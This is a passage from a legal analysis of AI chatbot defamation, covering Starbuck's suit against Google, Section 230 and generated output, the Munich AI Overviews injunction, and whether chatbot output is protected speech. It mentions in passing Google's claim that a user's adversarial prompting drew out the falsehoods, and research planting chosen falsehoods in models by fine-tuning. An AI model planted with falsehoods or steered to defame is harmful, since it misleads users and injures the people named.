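Adams distinguished *Walters* partly because Starbuck, unlike Walters, says he warned the company beforehand. Google also argued that its warnings to users negated malice, as OpenAI's warnings had helped to do in Georgia. Adams answered that she had no record of what Google's warnings contained or who saw them, and that Google had cited no case on how a warning affects a claim of intentional falsehood. She was right to treat intentional falsehood separately from accidental error. A notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is some evidence of good faith about accidental errors, but it would hardly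 excuse a company that had engineered the falsehood.

She also counted the models' invented sources in Starbuck's favour, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of malice. This part of her reasoning is weaker. A reporter who makes up a source knows that it doesn't exist, but a model's invention of an article isn't evidence of what any employee knew.

### Bringing malice home to a person

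When the defendant is an institution, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper's files held stories that contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but the Supreme Court ruled that this did not show what the staff responsible for the advertisement knew. Volokh writes that the malice must belong to Google the company and not to the AI. He is right to exclude the model, but under this rule Starbuck must still identify people within the company who had that state of mind.

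A newspaper story has a reporter who wrote it and an editor who approved it, but nobody at Google approved the sentence about the shooting. The people responsible might be the engineers who trained the model, the staff who maintain its filters, or a manager who decides which complaints deserve attention. A lawyer who read Starbuck's letters might have known about the falsehoods but had no control over the model, while an engineer who did have control might never have seen the letters. Starbuck could prove that Google received every warning and still lose if the rule requires one person to have had both the knowledge and the control.

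Google argued that the letters had gone to its legal department and not to the engineers. Adams was not convinced that the people responsible for policing outputs were outside the legal department. She noted that little case law applies the rule to AI systems, and called the creation and management of such tools "certainly a team effort". Her caution seems sensible, since a strict reading would reward a company for keeping complaints away from its engineers. *Harte-Hanks*, the case of the newspaper that did not listen to the tapes, suggests that courts would treat such deliberate avoidance as itself evidence of malice.

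To win, Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Google claimed that his complaint had to meet this standard, but Adams said it applies to proof after discovery. For the notice route, he will need the letters, a record of who read them, and evidence that someone responsible expected more fabrications and could have intervened. Sonnenberg could testify about whom she told in 2023, but her evidence would concern Bard, and Adams left open how much the early complaints show about a later model. Adams gave those complaints some weight because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might share a design.

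Showing that a developer engineered the falsehood requires evidence from a human source, such as an instruction, a set of training examples or an internal message. Getting Gemini to repeat its confession would not add to the evidence.

Surviving a motion to dismiss is weak evidence of how a case will end. OpenAI also lost such a motion in Georgia, as Volokh and Bambauer (2025) recalled in an earlier podcast, and then won on summary judgment.

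### Google's claim that Starbuck misused its tools

Google disputes how the 22 outputs came about. It told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its AI tools to make them hallucinate, and that he had failed to name anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). In its motion, quoted in Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025), Google asked "who was at the keyboard", whether the questions were leading, and whether the user wanted information or was engaged in "adversarial testing of the system". Google argued that Starbuck has no claim over the statements if he drew them out himself. A statement that only he read was never published in the legal sense, and people can't normally sue over a statement they set out to obtain.

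The dates partly support this argument. Fifteen of the 22 outputs come from eight days in August, starting just after the second letter, and they repeat the same few themes, which looks more like testing than curiosity. The complaint attributes some of the queries to a third party but mostly doesn't identify the user. Gemma was available in Google AI Studio, which is a site for software developers, not a consumer chatbot. A leading question could also explain Gemini's confession.

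Starbuck answers that other people saw such falsehoods too. He says that a member of a mothers' group found a Google-generated biography containing assault allegations, and that a stranger believed, because of something he had read on Google AI, that Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. He also relies on Gemini's figure of 2,843,917 users shown falsehoods about him. Adams thought the model might have tracked its users and counted correctly, and she inferred that some of those people had received the statements in the lawsuit. The figure only weakly supports that inference because it covers any falsehood about Starbuck. If Gemini produced it in September, as the order of the complaint suggests, it also can't include readers of the four October outputs.

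Google cited *Walters*, where the only reader had not been misled, to argue that Starbuck had to plead who read the outputs and in what circumstances. Adams replied that this would force plaintiffs to conduct discovery before discovery begins. She also said that a reader need not have believed the statement, because Delaware law requires only that a third party would understand it as defamatory. Richard Stevens, a lawyer writing for Mind Matters, notes that people whom a chatbot defames may never learn where or to whom it repeated the claim. Google's records could show much of this when it runs the model itself.

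They will be less useful for copies of Gemma that run elsewhere. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had falsely said Starbuck was accused of child rape and claimed that she had publicly defended him. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers. In a second letter, Blackburn objected that developers had already built the model into hundreds of other applications. The removal shows that Google could quickly cut off access to the falsehoods through AI Studio, but a court will have to ask which other copies Google still controlled when it failed to act.

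On damages, Google argued that Tennessee law applied because Starbuck lives there, and that Tennessee does not presume harm from a defamatory statement. Adams found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as injury. Starbuck had described his fear of an attack on his family, made worse by earlier death threats and the killing of another activist, Charlie Kirk. His account was enough under either state's law, so she did not have to choose between them. Walters, by contrast, had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

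Google made only three arguments, on damages, publication and actual malice. It assumed for the motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether Starbuck's claim is viable in what she called the "murky waters" of the law. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she had "punted" on the case's new questions.

### Complaints against Meta and Google that rest on notice

Starbuck had already brought a similar case against Meta. The dispute began in August 2024, when a Harley-Davidson dealership that disliked his campaigning posted a screenshot from Meta's chatbot, according to Fortune. In *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), he alleged that Meta had been telling people he took part in the Capitol riot and was arrested and charged. His lawyers demanded that Meta stop. Volokh says in the 2025 podcast that the company apparently made some changes, but months later a new voice feature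 reportedly repeated the claims and added that he had pleaded guilty.

An incomplete repair is harder to call reckless than doing nothing. Starbuck would have needed to show that someone responsible at Meta knew the voice feature could still repeat the falsehoods and released it anyway. No court decided the point, because the two sides settled in August 2025. Starbuck then advised Meta on bias in AI.

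In the same podcast, the law professor Jane Bambauer doubted that developers will always have a good technical way to prevent such repetitions. In a related argument in Delaware, Google said Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no authority requiring this in a complaint. Bambauer also suggested that some responsibility might fall on people who repost a chatbot's claims as true. Volokh replied that people who repost a claim about a public figure are protected if they sincerely believe it, however careless they are. He added that much of the harm comes from people who read an answer and quietly stop dealing with its subject.

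A newer suit may test notice more directly. James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over its AI Overviews. Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed in September 2026, under the stricter federal standard for complaints. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October alleging that the falsehoods continued until at least late September, long after he says he told Google about them. He says one of them, that he is serving a life sentence without parole, appeared in May 2025 and again in June 2026. If he can prove both dates and show that a warning reached the right people in between, he will not need to argue that notice of one falsehood amounted to notice of another.

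## Does Section 230 protect content that an AI system generates?

Google did not invoke Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's suit. This 1996 American statute shields online services from liability for content provided by others, and internet companies often raise it first when they are sued over words on their services. The chatbot company Character.AI also did not use it in a lawsuit over its product, and an interviewee told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably fails for chatbots. These omissions are weak evidence, since a company can leave a defence out of an early motion and raise it later. Still, a developer that thought the defence was strong would have good reason to use it, because winning would end the case without any inquiry into fault.

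Courts have applied the statute even to services that knew about the falsehood. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man told the company that an anonymous user was posting offensive advertisements with his phone number, and the Fourth Circuit ruled that he could not sue over the company's delay in removing them. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2025) describes a July 2025 California ruling that protected a website even though it refused to take down a user's accusations after the user had agreed to their removal. If that protection extended to a chatbot's own words, neither the shop owner's letter in the reported error nor Starbuck's warnings would have any legal effect.

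### What the statute requires

Section 230's central sentence, which the magazine Reason prints in full, forbids treating the provider of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". A defendant is protected only if all three quoted phrases apply to its case.

The definition of an interactive service covers nearly any website or app that connects many users to a server, so a company that runs a chatbot online should qualify. A developer that only releases a model for others to run on their own machines would have more trouble. The claim must also treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. A defamation claim always does, because publication is one of its elements, but a claim about a product's design sometimes does not. In August 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island let a man sue the operator of an anonymous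 tip service over defective design and missing warnings. Goldman's roundup calls the court's reasoning "clearly wrong".

The dispute about AI is mostly over the words "provided by another". The statute defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", one piece of content can have several providers, and a service that is one of them cannot treat the content as someone else's. Cistulli (2026) suggests that AI output may be neither the user's speech nor the platform's but "something entirely new". The statute has no such category, so a court would still have to ask whether another person provided the information. In the unforeseen error, the user typed a question about a shop owner and the fraud conviction first appeared in the answer, so it is hard to name anyone else who provided it.

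Courts read "in part" narrowly, because every website contributes something to its users' posts, even if only a text box, and a literal reading would leave almost no protection. They ask whether the service materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit developed this test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it offered set answers about whom they would live with. The court held that the site had helped to develop those answers, because it had required the information that allegedly broke the law against housing discrimination. The site kept its protection for what users wrote in an open box for additional comments, even when it was discriminatory, because the site had not asked them to write anything discriminatory.

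Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing law did not apply to choosing a flatmate. Section 230 is a defence, so a plaintiff who overcomes it must still prove the underlying wrong.

Language models build their answers from what other people have written, and a ruling about a data broker suggests how a court might view such answers. The plaintiffs in *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025) alleged that the company tracked people's activities online and offline and compiled the results into profiles for sale. A federal court in California treated LiveRamp as a content provider of the profiles because it was at least partly responsible for creating them, even though the facts in them originated with the people it tracked.

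### Advertisements, moderation and recommendations

The rulings most relevant to chatbot output concern scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal court in Northern California accepted that Meta could lose its Section 230 protection if it optimised the ads' appearance to attract clicks.

*Bouck v. Meta*, which Judge Richard Seeborg decided in the same district on 24 March 2026, also concerned the wording. Investors who had lost money in a scheme to inflate the price of a Chinese penny stock alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates additional text and images to go with an advertiser's message. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* quotes the judge's example of a user who wants to promise astronomical weekly returns and receives a batch of advertisements with new language. Seeborg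 accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration", but he wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta".

Goldman suggests that one could read *Bouck* as a general rule for generative AI, under which Section 230 protects text that a model copies verbatim from its index or its user, but not new text. The case is a weak precedent for that rule. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and that his decision does not bind other courts.

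The investors then lost on another ground. On 11 June Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped write the advertisements, the investors' complaint was that Meta's false statements had led them to buy shares, and a federal securities statute bars such suits under state law. Another judge in the district dismissed two similar cases in July. The statute would not bar the shop owner's defamation claim, which has nothing to do with buying shares.

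In the March ruling, Seeborg considered Meta's knowledge separately from Section 230, when he addressed the claim that Meta had aided a fraud. Meta argued that software had reviewed the advertisements with no human involved. Seeborg called this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to rely on the software. Goldman objects that Seeborg gave too little attention to when a machine can be said to know something. That criticism does not affect the Section 230 ruling, because there Seeborg asked who composed the advertisements, not what anyone at Meta knew about them.

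On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. He held that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had chosen the likenesses and the lies, while Meta's tools for spreading them were "content neutral". The law firm Quinn Emanuel argues that recent cases show plaintiffs framing their claims differently, not courts retreating wholesale from Section 230. *Bouck* and *Suddeth* fit that description well because they involved the same judge, the same company and much the same fraud.

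A service does not lose Section 230 protection merely by using AI. A model that only decides whether a post stays up, for example, has not written the post. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) reports that in *Ryan v. X* (2024), the Northern California court held that X could use generative AI to moderate posts without losing Section 230 protection.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. The Second Circuit held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019) that it protected algorithms that had suggested Hamas content to users, and the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of group recommendations in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* the same year. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child was TikTok's own expression and fell outside Section 230. A chatbot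 developer would struggle to claim protection under *Anderson*, because if choosing someone else's video is a company's own expression, composing a new sentence must be too. A court could also reject *Anderson* and still rule against the developer, because writing content is different from recommending it.

As of early December 2026, no American court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own defamatory answer. In August, Crowell & Moring called the status of generative output "an issue of first impression." *Walters v. OpenAI* did not resolve the question because Judge Cason decided it on other grounds.

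### The argument over a chatbot's own words

Most commentary holds that Section 230 does not apply. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that a company selling a chatbot's ability to write something new can hardly say that others provided the result, since a chatbot that only copied existing text would duplicate a search engine. Volokh and Bambauer also consider AI-generated content unprotected.

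Section 230 usually leaves victims free to sue whoever wrote the content, which supports this reading. If a Facebook user falsely accuses the shop owner of fraud, the statute protects Facebook, but the owner can still sue the user. If a model invents the accusation, immunity for the developer may leave the owner with nobody to sue.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that chatbots would fall outside Section 230, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The statute's definitions mention software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and Gorsuch thought that generating a poem or a polemic went beyond that. The Supreme Court then resolved the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark is not binding. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law, also opposed extending it to chatbots in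 2023, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. But courts give little weight to what legislators say about a statute decades after Congress passed it.

A developer could draw a better argument from the same definitions, which also mention software that organises, reorganises and translates content. Every sentence of a translation is new, yet Congress did not think providing translation software should take a company outside the statute. A chatbot's summary of a web page is a similar transformation. This argument works for a faithful summary, even of a false page, but it leaves open who provided an accusation that the page never contained.

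Search snippets offer the closest precedent for immunity. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together fragments from two unrelated court cases, so that the plaintiff's name appeared right after a reference to indecency with a child. No human had written that combination, and Google left it up after he complained. The Sixth Circuit still applied Section 230. But every word of the snippet came from the source, which is not true of many AI summaries, including the one about Wolf River if the company's complaint is accurate.

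Developers can also argue that the output depends on the user's prompt, an argument Reason attributes to Jess Miers. xAI has described the output of its image generator as "images and videos that users create". The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes those words against xAI in a dispute about free speech. A suit over sexual images of children made with Grok could test the limits of Section 230, according to *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026). The argument about the user's prompt is strongest when the user supplies the falsehood, for example by asking for a letter that calls the shop owner a convicted fraudster. It is weaker when the user only asks who owns the shop, because that prompt contains no accusation. Reason also mentions Goldman's view that the model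 and the user are co-creators, but this would not protect the developer, since a company responsible "in part" for content is also a content provider.

Some answers will contain both protected and unprotected material. In 2025, a federal court in Missouri considered a similar mixture in a case about a state senator who had reposted a false claim about a gunman's identity and added a caption about violent illegal immigrants. Section 230 did not cover the caption, because the senator had written it. A court could treat a chatbot's answer the same way, protecting an accurate quotation from a customer's review but not the model's added statement that the review led to a conviction.

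Developers may go further and argue that all output is a "remix" of other people's text from the training data. Daily Journal responds with Volokh's point that human speech also rearranges words the speaker has heard or read before. If rearrangement were enough for immunity, a newspaper columnist who publishes online could claim it too.

*Generative AI Will Break the Internet* predicts that courts will refuse protection to AI systems that contribute materially to content, and that the legal risk will hold back the growth of such systems online. That risk may be a reason for Congress to create a new protection, but it does little to show that Section 230 already covers these systems.

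Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced in 2023, proposed the opposite change, excluding generative AI from the statute. The exclusion covered claims involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI, so it might have exposed a website to liability for a post that a user wrote with a built-in tool. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no exclusion had become law by August 2026, when Crowell & Moring described the question as open. A failed bill is poor evidence of what an earlier Congress meant, and this one's sponsors may only have wanted to remove doubt. Those points weaken an argument that a developer might make, that nobody would have proposed an exclusion unless the statute already covered AI.

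### Whether steering changes the answer

Protection under Section 230 depends on who created or developed the information, not on why they did so. A developer can therefore be the content provider of an accusation that it never wanted, just as a newspaper is the author of its misprints. But proof that a developer steered the model towards an accusation is also strong proof that it helped to develop the accusation.

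The Second Circuit treated deliberate conduct in this way in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025). The company ran a kind of app store for car software, and some of the products disabled emissions controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with the makers of these products before launch. The court inferred that the company had "deliberately courted" them and therefore encouraged what was unlawful about the content. Goldman objects in his roundup that every app store works with its suppliers to make their products compatible. Purpose helps to answer that objection, because technical help that would look neutral if offered to everyone looks like participation when a company seeks out illegal products.

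A developer's lack of encouragement cannot turn a model's invention into information that somebody else provided. A developer might invert *EZ Lynk* and argue that a company that encouraged nothing has developed nothing. On that view, the statute would protect an unforeseen error but not a statement the developer ordered, and intent would settle the question. The references to neutral tools in *Suddeth* give the argument some support, as does Seeborg's remark there that the *Bouck* plaintiffs had portrayed Meta as a "co-conspirator". But courts devised these tests for services that carry other people's content, to decide when helping an author becomes co-authorship, and an unforeseen error by a model has no other author.

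For the reported error, the source of the words matters more than the letter of complaint. If the model invented the conviction, Section 230 probably never applied, and the letter becomes evidence of knowledge in an ordinary defamation case. If the chatbot was quoting a stranger's false review word for word, *Zeran* suggests that the developer may leave the quotation up even after learning that it is false. Adding new material to the quotation can change whether Section 230 applies. In July 2025 a Texas appeals court considered a website that had republished a news article under a headline about a legislator's "dishonorable" discharge, allegedly after learning that the article was inaccurate. Because the record was limited, the court declined to rule that Section 230 protected the site.

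If the model composed the accusation, its general slant matters little under Section 230, because the developer is already a content provider. Slant would matter more for a chatbot that only selected posts by other people. Under *Force* and *Dyroff*, a developer could probably choose which posts to promote without losing immunity, while *Anderson* would treat that choice as the developer's own expression. A selection system built to favour attacks on one group would also be hard to call "content neutral", as *Suddeth* required for its reasoning. Crowell & Moring already advise companies to avoid "prompt design, rewrites, and defaults steering outputs based on their content". This is sensible legal advice, but a company that follows it still has to explain where an invented fact came from.

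Section 230 seems least likely to protect a statement that the developer ordered, since the developer told the model what to say, but there may be an exception when the model repeats someone else's words. Suppose that an engineer finds a false article about the shop owner online, knows that it is false, and has the chatbot repeat it verbatim to anyone who asks. The information came from somebody else, and Goldman notes that Section 230 can apply to verbatim republication. A malicious developer might then escape liability that a careless one would face for an accusation its model invented. A judge who disliked that result could say that the developer contributed something of its own by instructing the chatbot to present the article as true.

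A deployer that uses another company's model can argue more plausibly than the developer that the accusation came from someone else. Evidence that the deployer requested the accusation in its system prompt would greatly weaken that argument, so steering may matter more for deployers than for developers.

The evidence usually emerges in discovery, and developers in the Ninth Circuit have lost one way of delaying it. In *California v. Meta* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises the court for treating the statute as a defence to liability rather than immunity from being sued. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) predicts longer and more expensive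 lawsuits. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that trial judges have also become more reluctant to apply the statute at the motion to dismiss stage in generative AI cases. A developer that loses such a motion in the Ninth Circuit may therefore have to hand over its prompts and training records before any appeals court considers whether Section 230 applied. If the output counts as the developer's own content, the developer may seek free-speech protection instead, but a follow-up by Crowell & Moring warns that generated output could have neither protection.

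### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has answered the question of authorship that American courts have left open. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries at issue in Wolf River's case. PPC Land (2026) reports that searches in January for a publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme had returned summaries describing disreputable business practices. The injunction covers false claims about two related companies, including that they lured customers into subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *liability* page, the AI had confused the companies with others that were dubious, and none of the linked sources made that connection.

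Google argued that it only aggregated third-party information. It asked the court to treat it as a hosting provider under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which exempts passive hosts from some liability. If the court refused, Google wanted it to apply the rule for search engines, which would make Google liable only after it was notified of an obvious violation.

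The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they arranged material under new headings, answered the question directly and made connections that appeared in none of the sources, and because Google alone controlled the software. A company could not be a passive host of content its own system had generated, and the Digital Services Act in any case allows courts to order an end to a violation. The argument about notice also failed on the facts. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, were told to use an online form, and resubmitted the complaint there. A search on 10 February still produced much the same claims.

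The links and the AI label did not protect Google either. German law takes account of people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and the court saw no reason to expect a casual reader of a summary to check its sources. Judge Cason gave warnings far more weight in *Walters*, although the reader in that case had inside knowledge of the subject.

The judges were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made, and a rule limited to obvious violations would leave no one responsible for subtler falsehoods. Marcus, in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*, relays a reader's suggestion that American law might reach the same result, since Section 230 has always concerned third-party speech. The reasoning about authorship carries over well to American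 law, but the Munich court also relied on a judgment that people need search engines to navigate the internet and do not need AI Overviews. Section 230 contains no such test of usefulness and gives a trivial website the same protection as a search engine.

Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction, or detention of its executives for up to six months. It can appeal, though PPC Land reports no appeal, and no higher court has confirmed the ruling. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had accepted that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview but dismissed that case because it found the disputed summary accurate when read in full.

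German courts can grant this kind of injunction without proof of fault, so the Munich judges did not need to find that anyone at Google had intended the accusations or been careless about them. To win damages as well, the publishers would generally have to prove at least negligence.

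## Does an intended message gain free-speech protection?

A developer seeking free-speech protection for a model's output has good reason to argue that it intended the message. The First Amendment stops American governments from restricting speech, and it also limits private lawsuits because a court that awards damages uses the power of the state. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to argue against rent control and a state fines it for doing so. Its best defence may be that the argument is the developer's own opinion, delivered through software. But if an engineer orders the chatbot to call a shop owner a convicted fraudster, proof that the developer intended that message makes it look like the developer's speech and also helps show that the developer is to blame for it.

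### When an act counts as speech

Written and spoken words normally count as speech without any test. When someone claims that an act is expressive, courts usually apply the test from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), a case about a student who displayed an American flag with a peace symbol taped to it. The person must have intended to convey a particular message, and observers must have been very likely to understand it. *Speech Certainty* (Austin and Levy, 2025) compares two later cases. A protester who burned a flag met the test, but law schools that kept military recruiters off campus did not, because someone who saw the recruiters working elsewhere couldn't tell whether the school disapproved of the military or had run out of rooms.

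The test matters for AI because a developer usually trains, prompts and filters a model but seldom writes the sentence that the user reads. A statement that the developer told the model to make easily meets the intent requirement, while an unforeseen error does not. A general slant is harder to classify, because the developer intended an attitude but no particular sentence. Courts disagree about how specific the message must be. According to Austin and Levy, some no longer require a particular message, and the federal appeals court that covers Florida asks only whether a reasonable person would see some sort of message.

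A developer that hides its steering will have difficulty meeting the requirement that observers understand the message. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that users would see any message in a safeguard that stops a conversation from becoming too sexual. A user who gets a hostile answer about some group may likewise blame the training data or the wording of the question. If the developer has also promised to be objective, it has publicly denied sending the message it now wants protected. The problem disappears if a court looks only at the words of the answer, since anyone can understand an answer that accuses someone of fraud, for example, but the court would then have to decide whose words they are.

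### The right to choose what to publish

The First Amendment also protects editors, who choose among other people's words. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that platforms are "making expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide what appears in users' main feeds. The Court relied on earlier rulings that a newspaper need not print a politician's reply and that parade organisers need not admit a group whose message they reject.

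Two parts of the opinion would help a developer with political views. A company that lets almost everything through is still protected when it excludes the few messages it dislikes. And a state may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance, which was Texas's stated purpose for its law.

It is less clear how far *Moody* applies to chatbots, because the platforms were choosing among posts that people had written. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the problem in a separate opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She wrote that if people decide to remove posts supporting a candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even though software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about owners who "hand the reins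 to an AI tool" and ask it to remove whatever is "hateful". Another Volokh Conspiracy writer complained that nobody in the case had raised the kinds of algorithm she discussed, and her opinion does not bind lower courts. Still, her distinction suggests that a developer that picks the position its chatbot will argue has a better claim to protection than one that only asks for helpful answers.

EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads Kagan's opinion as protecting only the enforcement of a platform's own content guidelines. On that reading, a developer with a secret slant would have no guideline to cite. This is probably too strict, since the newspaper that refused the politician's reply did not have to publish a statement of its biases first.

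### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida was among the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. Fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He took his own life in February 2024, moments after receiving a message from the chatbot, according to legal filings described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* lists her claims, including strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Most of these did not require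 her to prove that the company wanted to cause harm.

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its chatbots to software-controlled characters in video games. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reported, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. In her order, quoted by Courthouse News, she faulted the company for not explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The company had named other protected media without showing how its product resembled them.

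Akin Gump's title overstates the ruling. Conway did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, and she left room for the company to make a better argument later. The company sought permission to appeal immediately, and the free-speech group FIRE supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). But the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. No appeals court ruled on the question, and Conway's order does not bind other judges.

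Conway's reasoning drew heavy criticism. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) describes it as defying "law and logic", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also considers it mistaken. The comparison with video games makes her question reasonable, because a game's designers decide what they want its story to convey, although the critics can fairly say that nobody asks a novelist to explain why words are speech. Character Technologies could have answered her by showing that it had designed the character to convey particular ideas to users like Setzer. That would have strengthened its free-speech claim but badly damaged its defence to the rest of the suit.

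By relying on its users' rights, Character AI avoided having to claim the chatbot's words as its own. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* remarks that if the defendants in *Garcia* were neither the listeners nor the publishers, it is hard to say what their First Amendment role was.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Austin and Levy think a developer could never have satisfied Conway. They argue that words are a person's speech only if that person knows for certain, at the moment of speaking, what the words are, which they call "speech certainty". They imagine two websites that accept only pictures of plums. One programmer writes a rule to publish any image that is at least 70% purple. The rule will make mistakes, but the programmer knows exactly how it works. A second programmer trains a model that recognises plums 88% of the time,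 but this programmer can't say when or why the model will accept a peach. Austin and Levy conclude that only the first website's output is its programmer's speech. They apply the principle strictly, so partly controlling a model or partly explaining how it works is not enough.

Hilbert questions whether people have this certainty about their own words, since brain activity often precedes conscious awareness of an intention by a few hundred milliseconds. This objection is weak, because people still know what they are saying as they say it. A better objection is that the principle gives the wrong answer when a developer orders a particular statement. Suppose an engineer tells a chatbot to accuse a shop owner of fraud, and it does so in 99 of every 100 relevant answers. The engineer can't be certain about any single answer, so the accusation would not count as the developer's speech, even though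 the developer chose the message and the chatbot nearly always delivered it. A politician who gives a spokesman a script can't be certain of the result either, but the message is still the politician's.

Even if the output isn't the programmer's speech, it may still be protected, because listeners have rights too. Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, gives a simpler reason to deny protection to model-generated output, which is that it "is not human". He adds that the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech without "some connection to a user or receiver", which leaves the listener's claim open.

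In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a large language model's answers are not its developer's speech, because the developer did not set out to convey them. Someone who builds a bot to repost praise of Donald Trump has chosen a message and is speaking through the bot. Developers of large language models instead want a system that can say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but probably nobody at OpenAI wanted to tell the world about them. Salib accepts that training can give a model its developer's values and may itself be expressive, but he denies that this makes the model's answers the developer's speech. Similarly, a mother who teaches her child to be kind is not speaking when the child says, "I love Aunt Jennifer", and may not share the feeling.

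Salib's argument fits ordinary answers well but is weaker when a developer has chosen a message on one subject. He thinks it would be nearly impossible to make a model reliably express its creator's thoughts. That is too pessimistic for a single message, since researchers have planted chosen falsehoods in models through fine-tuning, and a line in a system prompt can sometimes be enough to make a model give a chosen message. Salib also argues that any intended message would be lost among the model's countless other outputs. That is hard to reconcile with *Moody*, where the Court protected the few choices a platform makes even though it carries almost everything else.

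In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) compare a developer to a newspaper publisher who hires reporters and sets their procedures without writing the articles. They admit that this argument "may prove too much", because companies influence their speech through many business decisions that the First Amendment does not protect. They think the developer's claim to protection is stronger when a small group has carefully crafted a model to reflect its own views, and they call the question hard when nobody could have predicted the output.

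Volokh and colleagues rely more on the rights of chatbot users. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive propaganda from foreign governments, whether or not those governments had any right to send it. By the same reasoning, a state that banned AI output critical of the government would harm readers even if no human had written it. Volokh and colleagues add that people use AI to create their own speech, much as they use cameras. European law could support a similar argument. Brown cites the legal scholar Marco Bassini, who sees no reason to exclude AI-generated content from the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it.

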